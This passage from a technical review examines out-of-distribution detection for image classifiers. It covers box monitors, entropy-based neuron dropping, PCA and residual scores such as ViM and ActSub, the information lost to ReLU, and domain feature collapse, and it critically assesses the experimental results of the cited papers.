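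Poor settings are a likely cause. The box monitor has only two settings listed on Monitizer's *Implemented Monitors* page, the watched layers and the clustering threshold, and the program had picked their values by random search. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the boxes did better than the three other monitors on noisy digits and most distorted digits. The box monitor ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network, so there was no second comparison.

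### Dropping neurons by entropy

Vedel tried to speed up the 2020 box monitor in *Optimization of novelty detection through the use of information entropy*, an undated student report from Aalborg University. Christian Schilling, one of the monitor's inventors, supervised the project. The idea was to skip a neuron if its values in a cluster were so spread out that almost any input would fall inside the interval.

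Vedel measures spread by Shannon entropy. For each side of each box, the method divides the range of recorded values into 30 equal bins and calculates the share pⱼ of values in each bin. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₃₀ ln p₃₀).

The entropy H is 0 if all the values share one bin and reaches its maximum, ln 30 ≈ 3.4, if they fill all the bins equally. The monitor stops checking a neuron in a given box if H exceeds 3.0, which is about the entropy of values spread evenly over 20 of the 30 bins.

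The entropy measure is flawed because its bins always span the data's own range. It therefore measures how evenly the values fill that range, not how wide the range is. Multiplying all of a neuron's values by 1,000 leaves its entropy unchanged. Two invented neurons show how far this measure can depart from its aim.

| Recorded values | Width of interval | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 3.40 | drop |
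| 99% between 0 and 1, the rest evenly spread up to 30 | 30 | 0.09 | keep |

The method drops the narrow interval, which would catch almost any unusual value, and keeps the wide one, which a few outliers have stretched until it accepts nearly everything. Comparing the width of a neuron's interval in one box with its range across all classes would better measure what Vedel wanted.

Evenness doesn't predict false alarms either. By the earlier ranking argument, a new value from the same continuous distribution is just as likely to fall outside the recorded range whether the values are evenly spread or bunched together.

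Vedel tested the method on MNIST with the digit 9 withheld from training, which left 54,051 training images. The network was ResNet50V2, a large image classifier, with an added layer of 128 neurons that the monitor watched. Each class had three clusters. Vedel chose the threshold of 3.0 by trial and error, aiming not to harm detection much. Only the test set still contained nines, so this tuning probably used the same images as the final evaluation.

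After the reduction, the monitor gave fewer warnings, both correct and false, and missed more wrong predictions. The proof rules out changes in the opposite direction, because Vedel formed the clusters before dropping any neurons. Vedel also reports that "novelty accuracy" improved. This could mean that nines made up a larger share of the remaining warnings, since the monitor can't have caught more of them.

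Checking the boxes became faster, but the total running time hardly changed, because most of it goes into running ResNet50V2 up to the watched layer, which the monitor needs however many neurons it watches. Vedel doesn't report how many of the 128 neurons the threshold removed, so readers can't work out how many detections were lost for each neuron dropped.

### Common ground and a missing comparison

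None of the three experiments compares the selected neurons with the same number chosen at random. If a random quarter of the neurons did as well as the quarter with the largest gradients, the ranking would add nothing, and the results would show only that the layer has a lot of redundancy.

Hinkamp and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by counting the neurons outside their usual ranges in networks for tabular data. Even before training, when the output weights are random and a gradient ranking would be arbitrary, their detector had a higher average AUROC than almost all of the 18 other methods they tested. Neurons can therefore be useful for detection without a learned influence on the class score.

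They also varied the width of the two watched layers from 10 to 3,000 neurons each. AUROC rose steeply, peaked at 750 neurons and then fell slightly. This suggests that extra neurons eventually stop helping. But the wider networks were also better classifiers, so changing the width isn't the same as dropping neurons from one fixed network. Hinkamp and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

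All three experiments showed that a monitor can give useful warnings while watching only part of a layer, but none found that watching fewer neurons detected more errors overall. Where the researchers varied other settings, these often mattered more than the number of neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the stop-sign monitor's warnings by a factor of seven. Removing the clusters from the Gaussian monitor reduced its detections on ordinary images by three-quarters, while removing three-quarters of its neurons reduced them by a tenth.

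## Principal components and the directions they discard

In the two-neuron example, a monitor on the sum missed (3, −3) and a monitor on the difference missed (4, 4). Applying principal component analysis (PCA) to detection in real networks involves the same choice between the directions in which the training data vary most and those in which they hardly vary.

### Scoring the part kept or the part thrown away

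To apply PCA to a layer, an engineer finds the principal components of the training vectors, measured from their mean μ. The engineer keeps the k directions with the largest variances, usually enough to cover a chosen share of the total, and makes them the columns of a matrix P. For a new activation vector h, the projection

ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ

is the nearest point to h that differs from the mean only along the kept directions. The remainder, h − ĥ, is the residual.

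A detector can replace h with ĥ and otherwise work as before, which makes sense if the low-variance directions hold mostly noise. It can instead score the length of the residual, called the reconstruction error, as the detector for computer networks mentioned earlier does. This makes sense if familiar inputs produce little activation along those directions and unfamiliar inputs produce more.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trace a flaw in reconstruction error to the length of the whole vector. Longer vectors tend to have longer residuals, and familiar inputs typically produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. The two-neuron example, where the kept direction is the sum and the mean is zero, shows the effect.

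| Vector | Length of kept part | Length of residual | Residual as a share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| (0.8, −0.8) | 0 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose (4, 2) comes from a familiar input with strong activations and (0.8, −0.8) from an unfamiliar one. The familiar vector has the longer residual, so it looks more anomalous. Dividing each residual's length by the vector's total length puts the two in the right order. But this ratio is the same for (200, 100) as for (4, 2), so a detector that uses it would accept both.

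After the division, it no longer matters which part the detector scores. The two parts are perpendicular, so the squares of their shares add up to 1. Ranking inputs by one share therefore gives the reverse of the ranking by the other.

ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the residual r with the class scores s₁, …, s_K:

ViM = α‖r‖ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The constant α brings the residual's length to the same scale as a typical largest class score. The negative logarithm is itself a detector, called energy. ViM therefore rates an input as unfamiliar if its residual is long, its class scores are low, or both.

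A PCA subspace is flat, but the region that familiar activations occupy may be curved. Kernel PCA, which Fang and colleagues applied to OOD detection in 2024, divides each vector by its length, measures its similarity to a few thousand training vectors, and runs PCA on those similarities. According to Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, Fang and colleagues found it more accurate than linear PCA and much faster than searching the training data for an input's nearest neighbours. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list average AUROCs of 87.5% for kernel PCA and 85.0% for nearest neighbours on a network trained on ImageNet.

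### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier's activations often approach a pattern called neural collapse. The activation vectors of each class cluster tightly around the class mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's output weights point along its mean. With K classes, the means differ from each other in at most K − 1 dimensions. In a fully collapsed ten-class network with 512 watched neurons, familiar inputs would therefore differ almost entirely along nine directions, leaving the other 503 nearly unused.

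Ammar and colleagues observed that OOD activations tend to be perpendicular to the subspace of in-distribution activations. Their score, NeCo, first released in 2023, is the length of an activation vector's projection onto the leading principal components divided by the vector's full length, ‖Pᵀh‖/‖h‖. A low score indicates an OOD input.

Two related scores project onto single class directions. CTM takes the largest cosine between h and any class's output weights. NCI uses only the weights w of the predicted class:

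NCI = wᵀ(h − μ)/‖h − μ‖ + α‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The second term is there to catch unfamiliar inputs with weak activations, which the first term, being a matter of direction, cannot see.

These scores should work best on networks that have collapsed, and some evidence supports this. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that CTM was the best detector on convolutional networks trained on TinyImageNet, which had the least within-class variation of their four training sets. CTM did less well on a vision transformer, whose output weights were poorly aligned with its class means.

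### Four projections, tested on many detectors

The same study is the broadest test of what PCA does to existing detectors. It trains a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tunes a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. It does this for both networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

For each training set, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used eight other image collections as OOD data. They sorted these into near, mid and far by distance from the training images in the embedding space of CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid sets are house numbers and three collections of scenes, and the far sets are Places365 and Textures. The farther sets aren't necessarily easier to detect, because a classifier that relies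 on texture may confuse images that CLIP places far apart.

The study compares four ways of projecting a vector. P_c and μ_c are the principal directions and mean of class c alone, and ŷ is the predicted class.

- Global: ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ
- Per class: ĥ_c = P_cP_cᵀ(h − μ_c) + μ_c, with the score for class c calculated from ĥ_c
- Class-averaged: the mean of ĥ_c over all classes
- Predicted-class: ĥ_ŷ, the projection for the class the network chose

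The main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Imagine accepting inputs one at a time, the most familiar first, and noting at each step what share of all inputs have been accepted wrongly. AUGRC is the average of these shares, here multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. If a share π of the inputs needs rejecting, it is related to AUROC by

AUGRC = 1,000 × [π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)].

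With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 2.5 units of AUGRC therefore correspond to one percentage point of AUROC.

To find the best detectors overall, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier rank them separately on each combination of data and training method. They use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance, then Conover's test to compare the detectors in pairs. They report the top group, whose members do not differ significantly in the pairwise tests. The November 2025 version corrected for the large number of pairwise tests. A later revision omits the correction and reports that applying it enlarges the average top group from 2.8 detectors to 5.0. Being left out of a top group is therefore weak evidence against a detector.

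They compare each detector's AUGRC with and without PCA using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses. The table shows the average reduction in AUGRC, so positive numbers mean that PCA helped. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| Detector | VGG-13, global | VGG-13, predicted class | ViT, global | ViT, predicted class |
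|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | +24.1 | +18.7 | −3.56* | −20.0 |
| pNML | −18.3 | +6.73 | −20.2 | +1.39* |
| GradNorm | +0.61 | +1.13 | +4.92 | +5.91 |
| CTM | +0.34 | −0.67 | −0.28* | −3.04 |
| NNGuide | +0.16 | −0.69 | −0.08* | −0.87 |
| Largest softmax probability | +0.07 | −1.33 | +0.55 | +0.22* |
| Energy | +0.01* | −0.21* | +0.63 | +0.03* |

pNML estimates how easily the last layer could be refitted to predict each possible label, GradNorm measures the size of the gradient with respect to the output weights, and NNGuide multiplies energy by similarity to nearby training vectors.

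Most of these effects are tiny. The global projection improved detection with the largest softmax probability on VGG-13 in 63 of 96 comparisons, which is highly significant by the test, but the average gain is only about 0.03 percentage points of AUROC. The comparisons also aren't independent, since the same networks are tested on all eight OOD sets, so the p-values probably overstate the significance. Only a few effects are large enough to matter in practice, such as the gain of roughly ten points for the Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13.

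The table omits reconstruction error because it is defined only when there is a projection. Compared with its global version, the predicted-class version reduced AUGRC by 38.6 on VGG-13, where it was better in all 32 comparisons, and by 11.6 on the ViT. A subspace fitted to one class leaves out the directions that separate the other classes, so an input that moves along those directions now has a large residual.

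The class-averaged projection was harmful almost everywhere. It raised the AUGRC of reconstruction error by 116 on VGG-13 and of GradNorm by 41 on the ViT. Judging from the formula, this may be because ĥ_c stays close to μ_c for any input when each class keeps only a few directions. The average over classes then stays close to the overall mean, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs are projected to nearly the same point.

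Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the global projection helps CTM and NNGuide on mid-OOD images by removing textures and colours that unfamiliar images share with familiar ones. They argue that the activations of familiar images hardly change. Their measurements only partly support this, because the projection tripled their measure of variation within classes on CIFAR-100, from 0.0079 to 0.0259. No experiment in the study isolates texture or colour, so their explanation remains a guess.

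### Splitting activations by their effect on the output

PCA ranks directions by how much familiar activations vary along them. Zöngür and colleagues rank them by how much they change the class scores. If the scores are s = Wa, where a is the activation vector and W the matrix of output weights, the singular value decomposition

W = UΣVᵀ

gives a set of perpendicular directions in activation space, the columns of V. Moving one unit along a direction changes the score vector by a length equal to that direction's singular value, found on the diagonal of Σ. The first k directions are "decisive" and the rest "insignificant". Zöngür and colleagues choose k so that the decisive and insignificant parts of the training vectors have about the same average length.

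A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 activations, so at least 1,048 independent directions in activation space have no effect on the scores. One further direction raises every score equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Even the network from the 2020 slides, which has only two neurons, has a direction of this last kind. Its scores are 1.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ for A and 0.1h₁ + 0.8h₂ for B, so adding (0.70, 1.16) to the activations raises both by 1. The training vector (0.38, 0.51) becomes (1.08, 1.67), and its softmax confidence stays the same. A softmax threshold cannot detect this change, but the new vector is far outside the box for A.

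Zöngür and colleagues argue that insignificant directions are useful because training should do little to shape them, so they behave like the features of a random network. The argument is loose, since W and the earlier layers change throughout training, but their experiments give it some support. They scored ImageNet test inputs by average cosine similarity to the most similar training vectors, using different parts of the activation vector. The figures are AUROCs on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD.

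| Part used for cosine similarity | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Whole vector | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |

Throwing away the decisive directions improved far-OOD detection by five points and cost four on near-OOD. Throwing away the insignificant ones made both worse.

The near-OOD result reverses with a different score, SCALE. SCALE is one of the activation-shaping methods, which clip, prune or rescale activations before calculating the energy. Two vectors with identical class scores can still differ in insignificant directions. If this gives them different largest activations, SCALE treats them differently. Applying SCALE to the decisive part alone, instead of the whole vector, raised its near-OOD result from 81.4% to 84.9% and lowered its far-OOD result from 96.5% to 93.6%.

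The full method, ActSub, multiplies the two scores, with an exponent that sets their balance. It reached 84.2% and 97.0%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 52.6% of the near-OOD images, an improvement on SCALE's 59.8%.

Zöngür and colleagues repeated the cosine test on the PCA residual, after removing 512 components that held 95% of the variance, and far-OOD detection was 71.6%. When they also put the softmax-invariant direction in the residual, detection rose to 90.6%. PCA had kept that direction among the main components because familiar activations vary a lot along it, even though it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities.

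The usefulness of the insignificant part also depends on the network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it averaged only 76.2% over four OOD sets, with 96.4% on textures and between 65% and 73% on the other three. The decisive part alone reached 95.0%, and adding the insignificant part raised this to only 95.4%. Activation shaping doesn't always help either. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier combined ReAct, which clips large activations, with nine scores on VGG-13, and the average AUGRC got worse for all nine.

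### Reducing all layers without PCA

Both studies work on the last hidden layer. DROOD, which Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy (2025) describe in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduces every layer of a network and doesn't use PCA to do it. In a convolutional layer, neurons form channels, each of which applies one filter across the image. DROOD works as follows:

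1. Keep only the largest activation in each channel.
2. For each class, calculate how extreme this maximum is among the training images of that class, as a two-sided p-value.
3. Estimate the probability density of the p-value for each class and add up the log-densities over all channels. This treats channels as independent and leaves one number per class for each layer.
4. Measure the average distance from this short vector to its five nearest training vectors.
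5. Turn each layer's distance into another p-value, using separate validation images, and multiply the p-values of all layers.

The detector warns if the product is below a threshold. For a CIFAR-10 network, a layer with hundreds of channels shrinks to ten numbers before the distance calculation.

Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues compared DROOD with OpenPCS-Class, which applies PCA to the intermediate layers and fits a Gaussian to the result. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four OOD sets, DROOD averaged an AUROC of 99.15% on ResNet34, against 97.01% for OpenPCS-Class. On DenseNet the figures were 98.34% and 94.93%, and on a vision transformer 99.79% and 99.43%.

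This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using PCA instead of channel maxima, because the two detectors also differ in nearly every later step. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues also had to adapt OpenPCS-Class, originally a transformer method, to the convolutional networks. MaSF, an older detector that also uses channel maxima and p-values, gives a better idea of how much the later steps matter. It came within about one point of DROOD's average on every network and slightly beat it on the transformer. But on DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, MaSF reached 89.89%, below the PCA method's 91.85%.

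### Noise for one score, evidence for another

These results look contradictory if low-variance directions must be either noise or evidence. They make more sense if the answer depends on the score.

The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the estimated variance there. A deviation of 0.1 where the variance is 0.0001 adds 100 to the squared distance, as much as a deviation of 10 where the variance is 1. Small errors in the smallest variances can therefore dominate the distance, which is probably why removing those directions helped so much on VGG-13. Energy and the largest softmax probability depend on the activations through the output weights, which may already be small in the same directions. If so, removing those directions with PCA has little effect on these scores.

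pNML relies partly on the component of h that is perpendicular to the training activations. The global projection removes most of this component, and it made pNML much worse on both networks.

In the fine-tuned transformer, PCA helps some detectors but removes information that others need. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier argue that the transformer's activations still contain features from pretraining that the new task doesn't need. These could disturb the class probabilities, which would explain why GradNorm and the softmax scores improved when PCA removed them. But unfamiliar images may activate these features more than familiar ones do. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, ViM and the plain residual length made up the top group for far-OOD images, and both need the part that PCA discards.

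In the ImageNet tests, the insignificant directions were most useful for far-OOD inputs and the decisive ones for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes and may differ from them in the features that separate those classes. But on the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, reconstruction error was in the top group even for near-OOD images.

### What carries over to boxes

None of the three studies tests a box monitor. Most of their detectors use lengths, angles or distances, which combine many coordinates into one number, whereas a box checks each coordinate separately.

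The loss of discarded directions also affects boxes, because a box fitted after a projection can't detect a change that the projection removes. A box around the leading principal components would therefore lose the evidence that ViM and reconstruction error use. One remedy, which these studies don't try, is to also set an upper limit on the residual's length. In the two-neuron example, every training vector has a residual of length 0.71. A monitor on the sum accepts (3, −3), but the extra limit would reject it because its residual has length 4.24.

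By the ranking argument, one upper limit on the length of the residual adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the false-alarm rate, or 0.02% with 6,000 training vectors. Giving each of 1,536 discarded components its own interval could add up to 51%. The 0.02% bound holds only if the engineer fits PCA on one set of images and the limit on another. Fitting PCA keeps the residuals of its own training vectors short, so new familiar inputs will tend to have longer ones.

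Removing directions doesn't help a box in the same way as it helps the Mahalanobis distance, where the gain is large. A box never divides by a variance, so a badly estimated variance cannot dominate the result. Removing directions can still reduce a box's false alarms, but only because an in-distribution input then has fewer intervals to fall outside, and a high-variance direction adds as much to that risk as a low-variance one.

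A box on the original neurons can detect a change in any direction, because a large enough change takes some neuron out of its range. But it can be much less sensitive than a residual score. If a change is spread evenly over 2,048 neurons, each neuron moves by only about 1/45 of the total length, and all of them may stay inside their intervals while the residual is far longer than usual. The box is more sensitive when the whole change falls on one neuron with a narrow range, because the same deviation may barely affect the length of the 2,048-dimensional residual.

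## What nonlinear layers discard before monitoring

A monitor cannot recover information that the network discards before the monitored layer, whereas an engineer can restore directions that PCA discards after training. If two inputs produce the same activations in one layer, they produce the same activations in every later layer, so no box, distance or residual calculated from those layers can tell the inputs apart.

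### What ReLU sets to zero

ReLU turns pre-activations of −3 and −0.1 into the same activation, 0. If a neuron's pre-activations on the training data range from −0.1 to 2, its activations range from 0 to 2. A box on activations therefore accepts a new input with a pre-activation of −3, while a box on pre-activations rejects it.

The small network from the 2020 slides has this weakness. The training input (0.9, 0.2) has a first pre-activation of −0.02 and belongs to class B, whose box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The input (21, −10) is far from this training input and has pre-activations of −12.2 and 0.3. ReLU turns these into (0, 0.3), the network predicts B, and the monitor accepts the input because (0, 0.3) is inside B's box.

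A layer can avoid the loss by pairing each neuron with one that has the opposite weights. For a single number x, the pair outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and x is the first minus the second. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) notes that this takes 2n neurons for n inputs. No layer with fewer than 2n neurons can keep all inputs distinct, according to *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020). A layer with random weights needs more, because about half its neurons are inactive for any given input and enough must stay active even for the least favourable input direction.

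Classifiers usually get narrower towards the output. The CIFAR-10 network that Hashemi and colleagues monitored ends with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons. The 128-neuron layer never outputs a negative number, so another layer of 128 ReLU neurons could pass its outputs on unchanged. But the last hidden layer has only 64 neurons, so even without ReLU it would discard at least 64 of the 128 directions, as a linear projection does.

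These results cover every possible input to a layer, but real data occupy only part of that space. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) therefore analyses information loss in terms of the weights, the biases and the region the data come from. A narrow layer may give all familiar inputs different outputs and still map an unfamiliar input to the same output as a familiar one.

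### Pre-activations compared with activations

A monitor can read pre-activations without extra computation, since the network calculates them anyway. In an appendix, Hashemi and colleagues compared pre-activations with activations on the last two hidden layers of their CIFAR-10 network. They used their clustered Gaussian monitor with the best number of clusters for each, which was three for pre-activations and two for activations. The table gives true positive rates for six of the eleven test sets.

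| Inputs the network got wrong | 128 neurons, pre-activations | 128 neurons, activations | 64 neurons, pre-activations | 64 neurons, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 11.78% | 3.27% | 21.71% | 1.58% |
| Traffic signs | 37% | 7% | 39% | 3% |
| Textures | 7% | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 12% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.69% | 1.05% | 26.20% | 0.44% |
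| Changed contrast | 26.77% | 7.59% | 32.42% | 4.04% |

Pre-activations did better on all eleven test sets in both layers. The monitors on activations never reached 10%, the rate for random warnings.

One possible reason is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations than familiar ones. If a neuron is often inactive in a cluster, its interval of two standard deviations around the mean includes zero, so the monitor accepts any weak activation as normal. A pre-activation can fall below the interval, which counts as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

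In the same paper, a Gaussian monitor without clusters caught 10.82% of the errors on ordinary images using activations in the 128-neuron layer. That is three times the rate of the clustered monitor on the same activations, and twice the 5.20% that an unclustered monitor caught using pre-activations in the 64-neuron layer. The advantage of pre-activations therefore seems to depend on clustering, at least on this network.

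A box around pre-activations, however, gives more false alarms than one around activations whose recorded minimum is zero, because pre-activations can fall below their interval as well as rise above it.

### The inputs a box accepts

We can also ask which inputs a box accepts, instead of which activation vectors. In the first layer, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so each interval sets two linear limits on the input. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the accepted inputs then form a single convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents. In the slides' network, the box for class A accepts the inputs that satisfy

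0.30 ≤ −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≤ 0.52

0.45 ≤ 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 0.51,

which is a parallelogram.

For a box on first-layer pre-activations, they prove that the accepted region is bounded exactly when the rank of the weight matrix equals the number of inputs, that is, when every change to the input changes at least one pre-activation. The slides' network meets this condition, but its monitor uses activations instead. For class B, the lower limit of 0 on the first activation excludes no inputs, so the accepted region is an unbounded strip containing (21, −10).

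Yahiaoui and colleagues expect the rank condition to hold almost always, because the first layer usually has more neurons than the network has inputs. This assumption is less reliable for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a fully connected first layer with fewer than 784 neurons cannot meet the condition.

For deeper layers, the set of inputs that the box accepts can break into pieces. A ReLU network divides its input space into activation regions, and within each region every neuron is either always active or always inactive. Each pre-activation within a region is therefore again an affine function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The accepted inputs in each region form a polyhedron, and the whole accepted set is the union of these polyhedra.

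Yahiaoui and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of pieces. Suppose the box covers the pre-activations of every neuron in the network, and n of its intervals include both negative and positive values. Only those n neurons can switch between active and inactive inside the box, so there are at most 2ⁿ pieces. If the first layer meets the rank condition, every piece is bounded.

This limit does not apply to a box on one later layer. For example, suppose a network has one input x, two first-layer neurons that output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third neuron that adds their outputs, so its pre-activation is |x|. If the training inputs run from 1 to 2, a box on the third neuron alone is [1, 2]. This interval does not cross zero, so the formula would allow only one piece, but the box accepts two, from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1, because the third neuron has the same pre-activation for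 x and −x. A box on all three neurons rejects −1.5, because the first neuron's pre-activation must also lie between 1 and 2.

Suppose the training data also include the inputs from −2 to −1. The intervals of both first-layer neurons become [−2, 2], so n = 2 and the limit is four pieces, though only two contain any inputs. Grouping the training inputs by which neurons are active would give two boxes with one piece each, which is why Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster by activation pattern.

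With 40 intervals that cross zero, the limit is about 1.1 trillion pieces. Real networks should stay far below this. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick, who found that the number of activation regions in typical networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Training on a single domain

Training can also leave a network insensitive to a feature that would have shown that an input was unfamiliar. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Every image shows colon tissue, so recognising colon tissue doesn't help the network tell one tissue type from another.

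Their argument uses mutual information. I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reveals about b, and it is zero if the two are independent. They divide an input x into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, and assume that the two are independent. The network turns x into a representation z, such as the activation vector of its last hidden layer. The proof has four steps:

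1. Assume that z keeps everything in x that helps predict the label, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y).
2. Assume that training minimises I(x; z) − βI(z; y), which penalises information about the input and rewards information about the label. By step 1, the second term is the same for every candidate z, so only I(x; z) matters.
3. Split this into I(x; z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z | x_y), where the last term is what z reveals about the domain features once the class features are known. The first term cannot be smaller than the information needed for the label, and the second is positive if z contains any information about the domain features.
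4. A representation that ignores the domain features can reach the minimum, so the best z has I(x_d; z) = 0.

The proof is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Classifiers don't train on this loss, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Taken literally, the theorem also implies too much, because the smallest representation that preserves the label is the label itself. Every image of a class would then produce the same vector, and the boxes would shrink to points.

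The mutual information is also defined on the training data, where the domain never changes. The theorem can therefore show that the network ignores variation in the domain features among tissue images, but not how it responds to a handwritten digit. A follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), solves this problem for a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Giving weight to a direction that doesn't help classification only increases the penalty, so the best model gives it none. Shifting an input along that direction then leaves its representation unchanged, even if the training inputs never varied along it.

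For partial compression, the 2025 paper uses Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest possible error rate for a given amount of information. Suppose half the test inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere. If z contains 0.1 bits about which half an input belongs to, every detector that uses z will misclassify at least 32% of inputs. Good detection therefore proves that z contains information about the domain, but poor detection may just mean that the detector doesn't use it.

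### Digits mistaken for tissue

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, food, rocks, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a third of the classes to use as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. The inputs from other domains were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and four sets of ordinary photographs. They repeated the tests with five random choices of withheld classes.

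They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 and DINOv2 networks on each dataset. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from a large and varied image collection without labels. They also tried a two-stage detector. The first stage, a "domain filter", measures an image's distance to its nearest training images in the activations of an unchanged DINOv2, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network then checks the remaining images.

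The table gives FPR95, here the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Each figure is an average over ten datasets, excluding the rocks.

| Detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 16.2% |
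| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned DINOv2 | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, unchanged DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours on ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Telling a digit from a tissue sample should be easy, so 38.9% is a poor result. With satellite images, softmax confidence even did slightly worse at detecting images from other domains (49.8%) than withheld types of land use (41.3%).

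The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence for the theory because they compare the same network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one domain raised FPR95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, while detection of withheld classes improved. The domain filter's success is weaker evidence because it shows that DINOv2 represents the domain, but not that the classifier has lost it.

In fact, the classifiers had kept a good deal of domain information, which I(x_d; z) = 0 would rule out. On kidney tissue, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 76.6% for other domains, but the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the same network's activations, had 3.8%. Softmax confidence did not capture the information that was still in the activations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause poor detection and that they did not measure the mutual information directly.

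Some of their examples also make the failure look worse than it is. The abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for digits shown to the colon-tissue network, but the detailed results show that this is the average over all the other domains and that the figure for digits is 38.2%. They also cite an FPR95 of 41% for chest X-rays on the same network as evidence that even nearby domains are hard to detect. That figure comes from ReAct, while plain softmax confidence had an FPR95 of only 3.3%.

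A few odd training images can weaken the filter by raising its threshold. The rock collection, for example, includes what looks like a marble countertop. The threshold for rocks was nearly four times the one for colon tissue, and the filter combined with nearest neighbours still had an FPR95 of 52.5% on other domains. Accepting 98% of training images instead of 99% lowered the FPR95 to 27.9% but caused more false alarms.

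### Restoring lost features with a teacher

The domain filter requires a second network at run time. In their 2026 follow-up, Yang and colleagues try to put the missing information into the classifier itself, with DINOv2 as a "teacher" during training:

1. Run the teacher on the training images and calculate the mean vector of each class.
2. Remove from each teacher vector the directions in which the class means differ. The remainder describes variation within classes, such as style and texture.
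3. Train the classifier as usual, but attach a small extra network that must predict this remainder from the classifier's last hidden layer. The loss adds 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the true remainder.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra network.

The method needs no unfamiliar images and adds no computation at run time. On ResNet-50, it improved all eight detectors tested. The table shows the FPR95 of five of these detectors, averaged over eight datasets that now include the rocks.

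| Detector | Other domains, before | Other domains, after | Withheld classes, before | Withheld classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |

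The FPR95 on other domains fell by nearly half with the Mahalanobis distance, though the unchanged teacher reached 1.09%. The teacher alone had an FPR95 of 81.21% on withheld classes, so it couldn't replace the classifier's own features. When the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, the Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher adds little when the classifier starts from the same weights.

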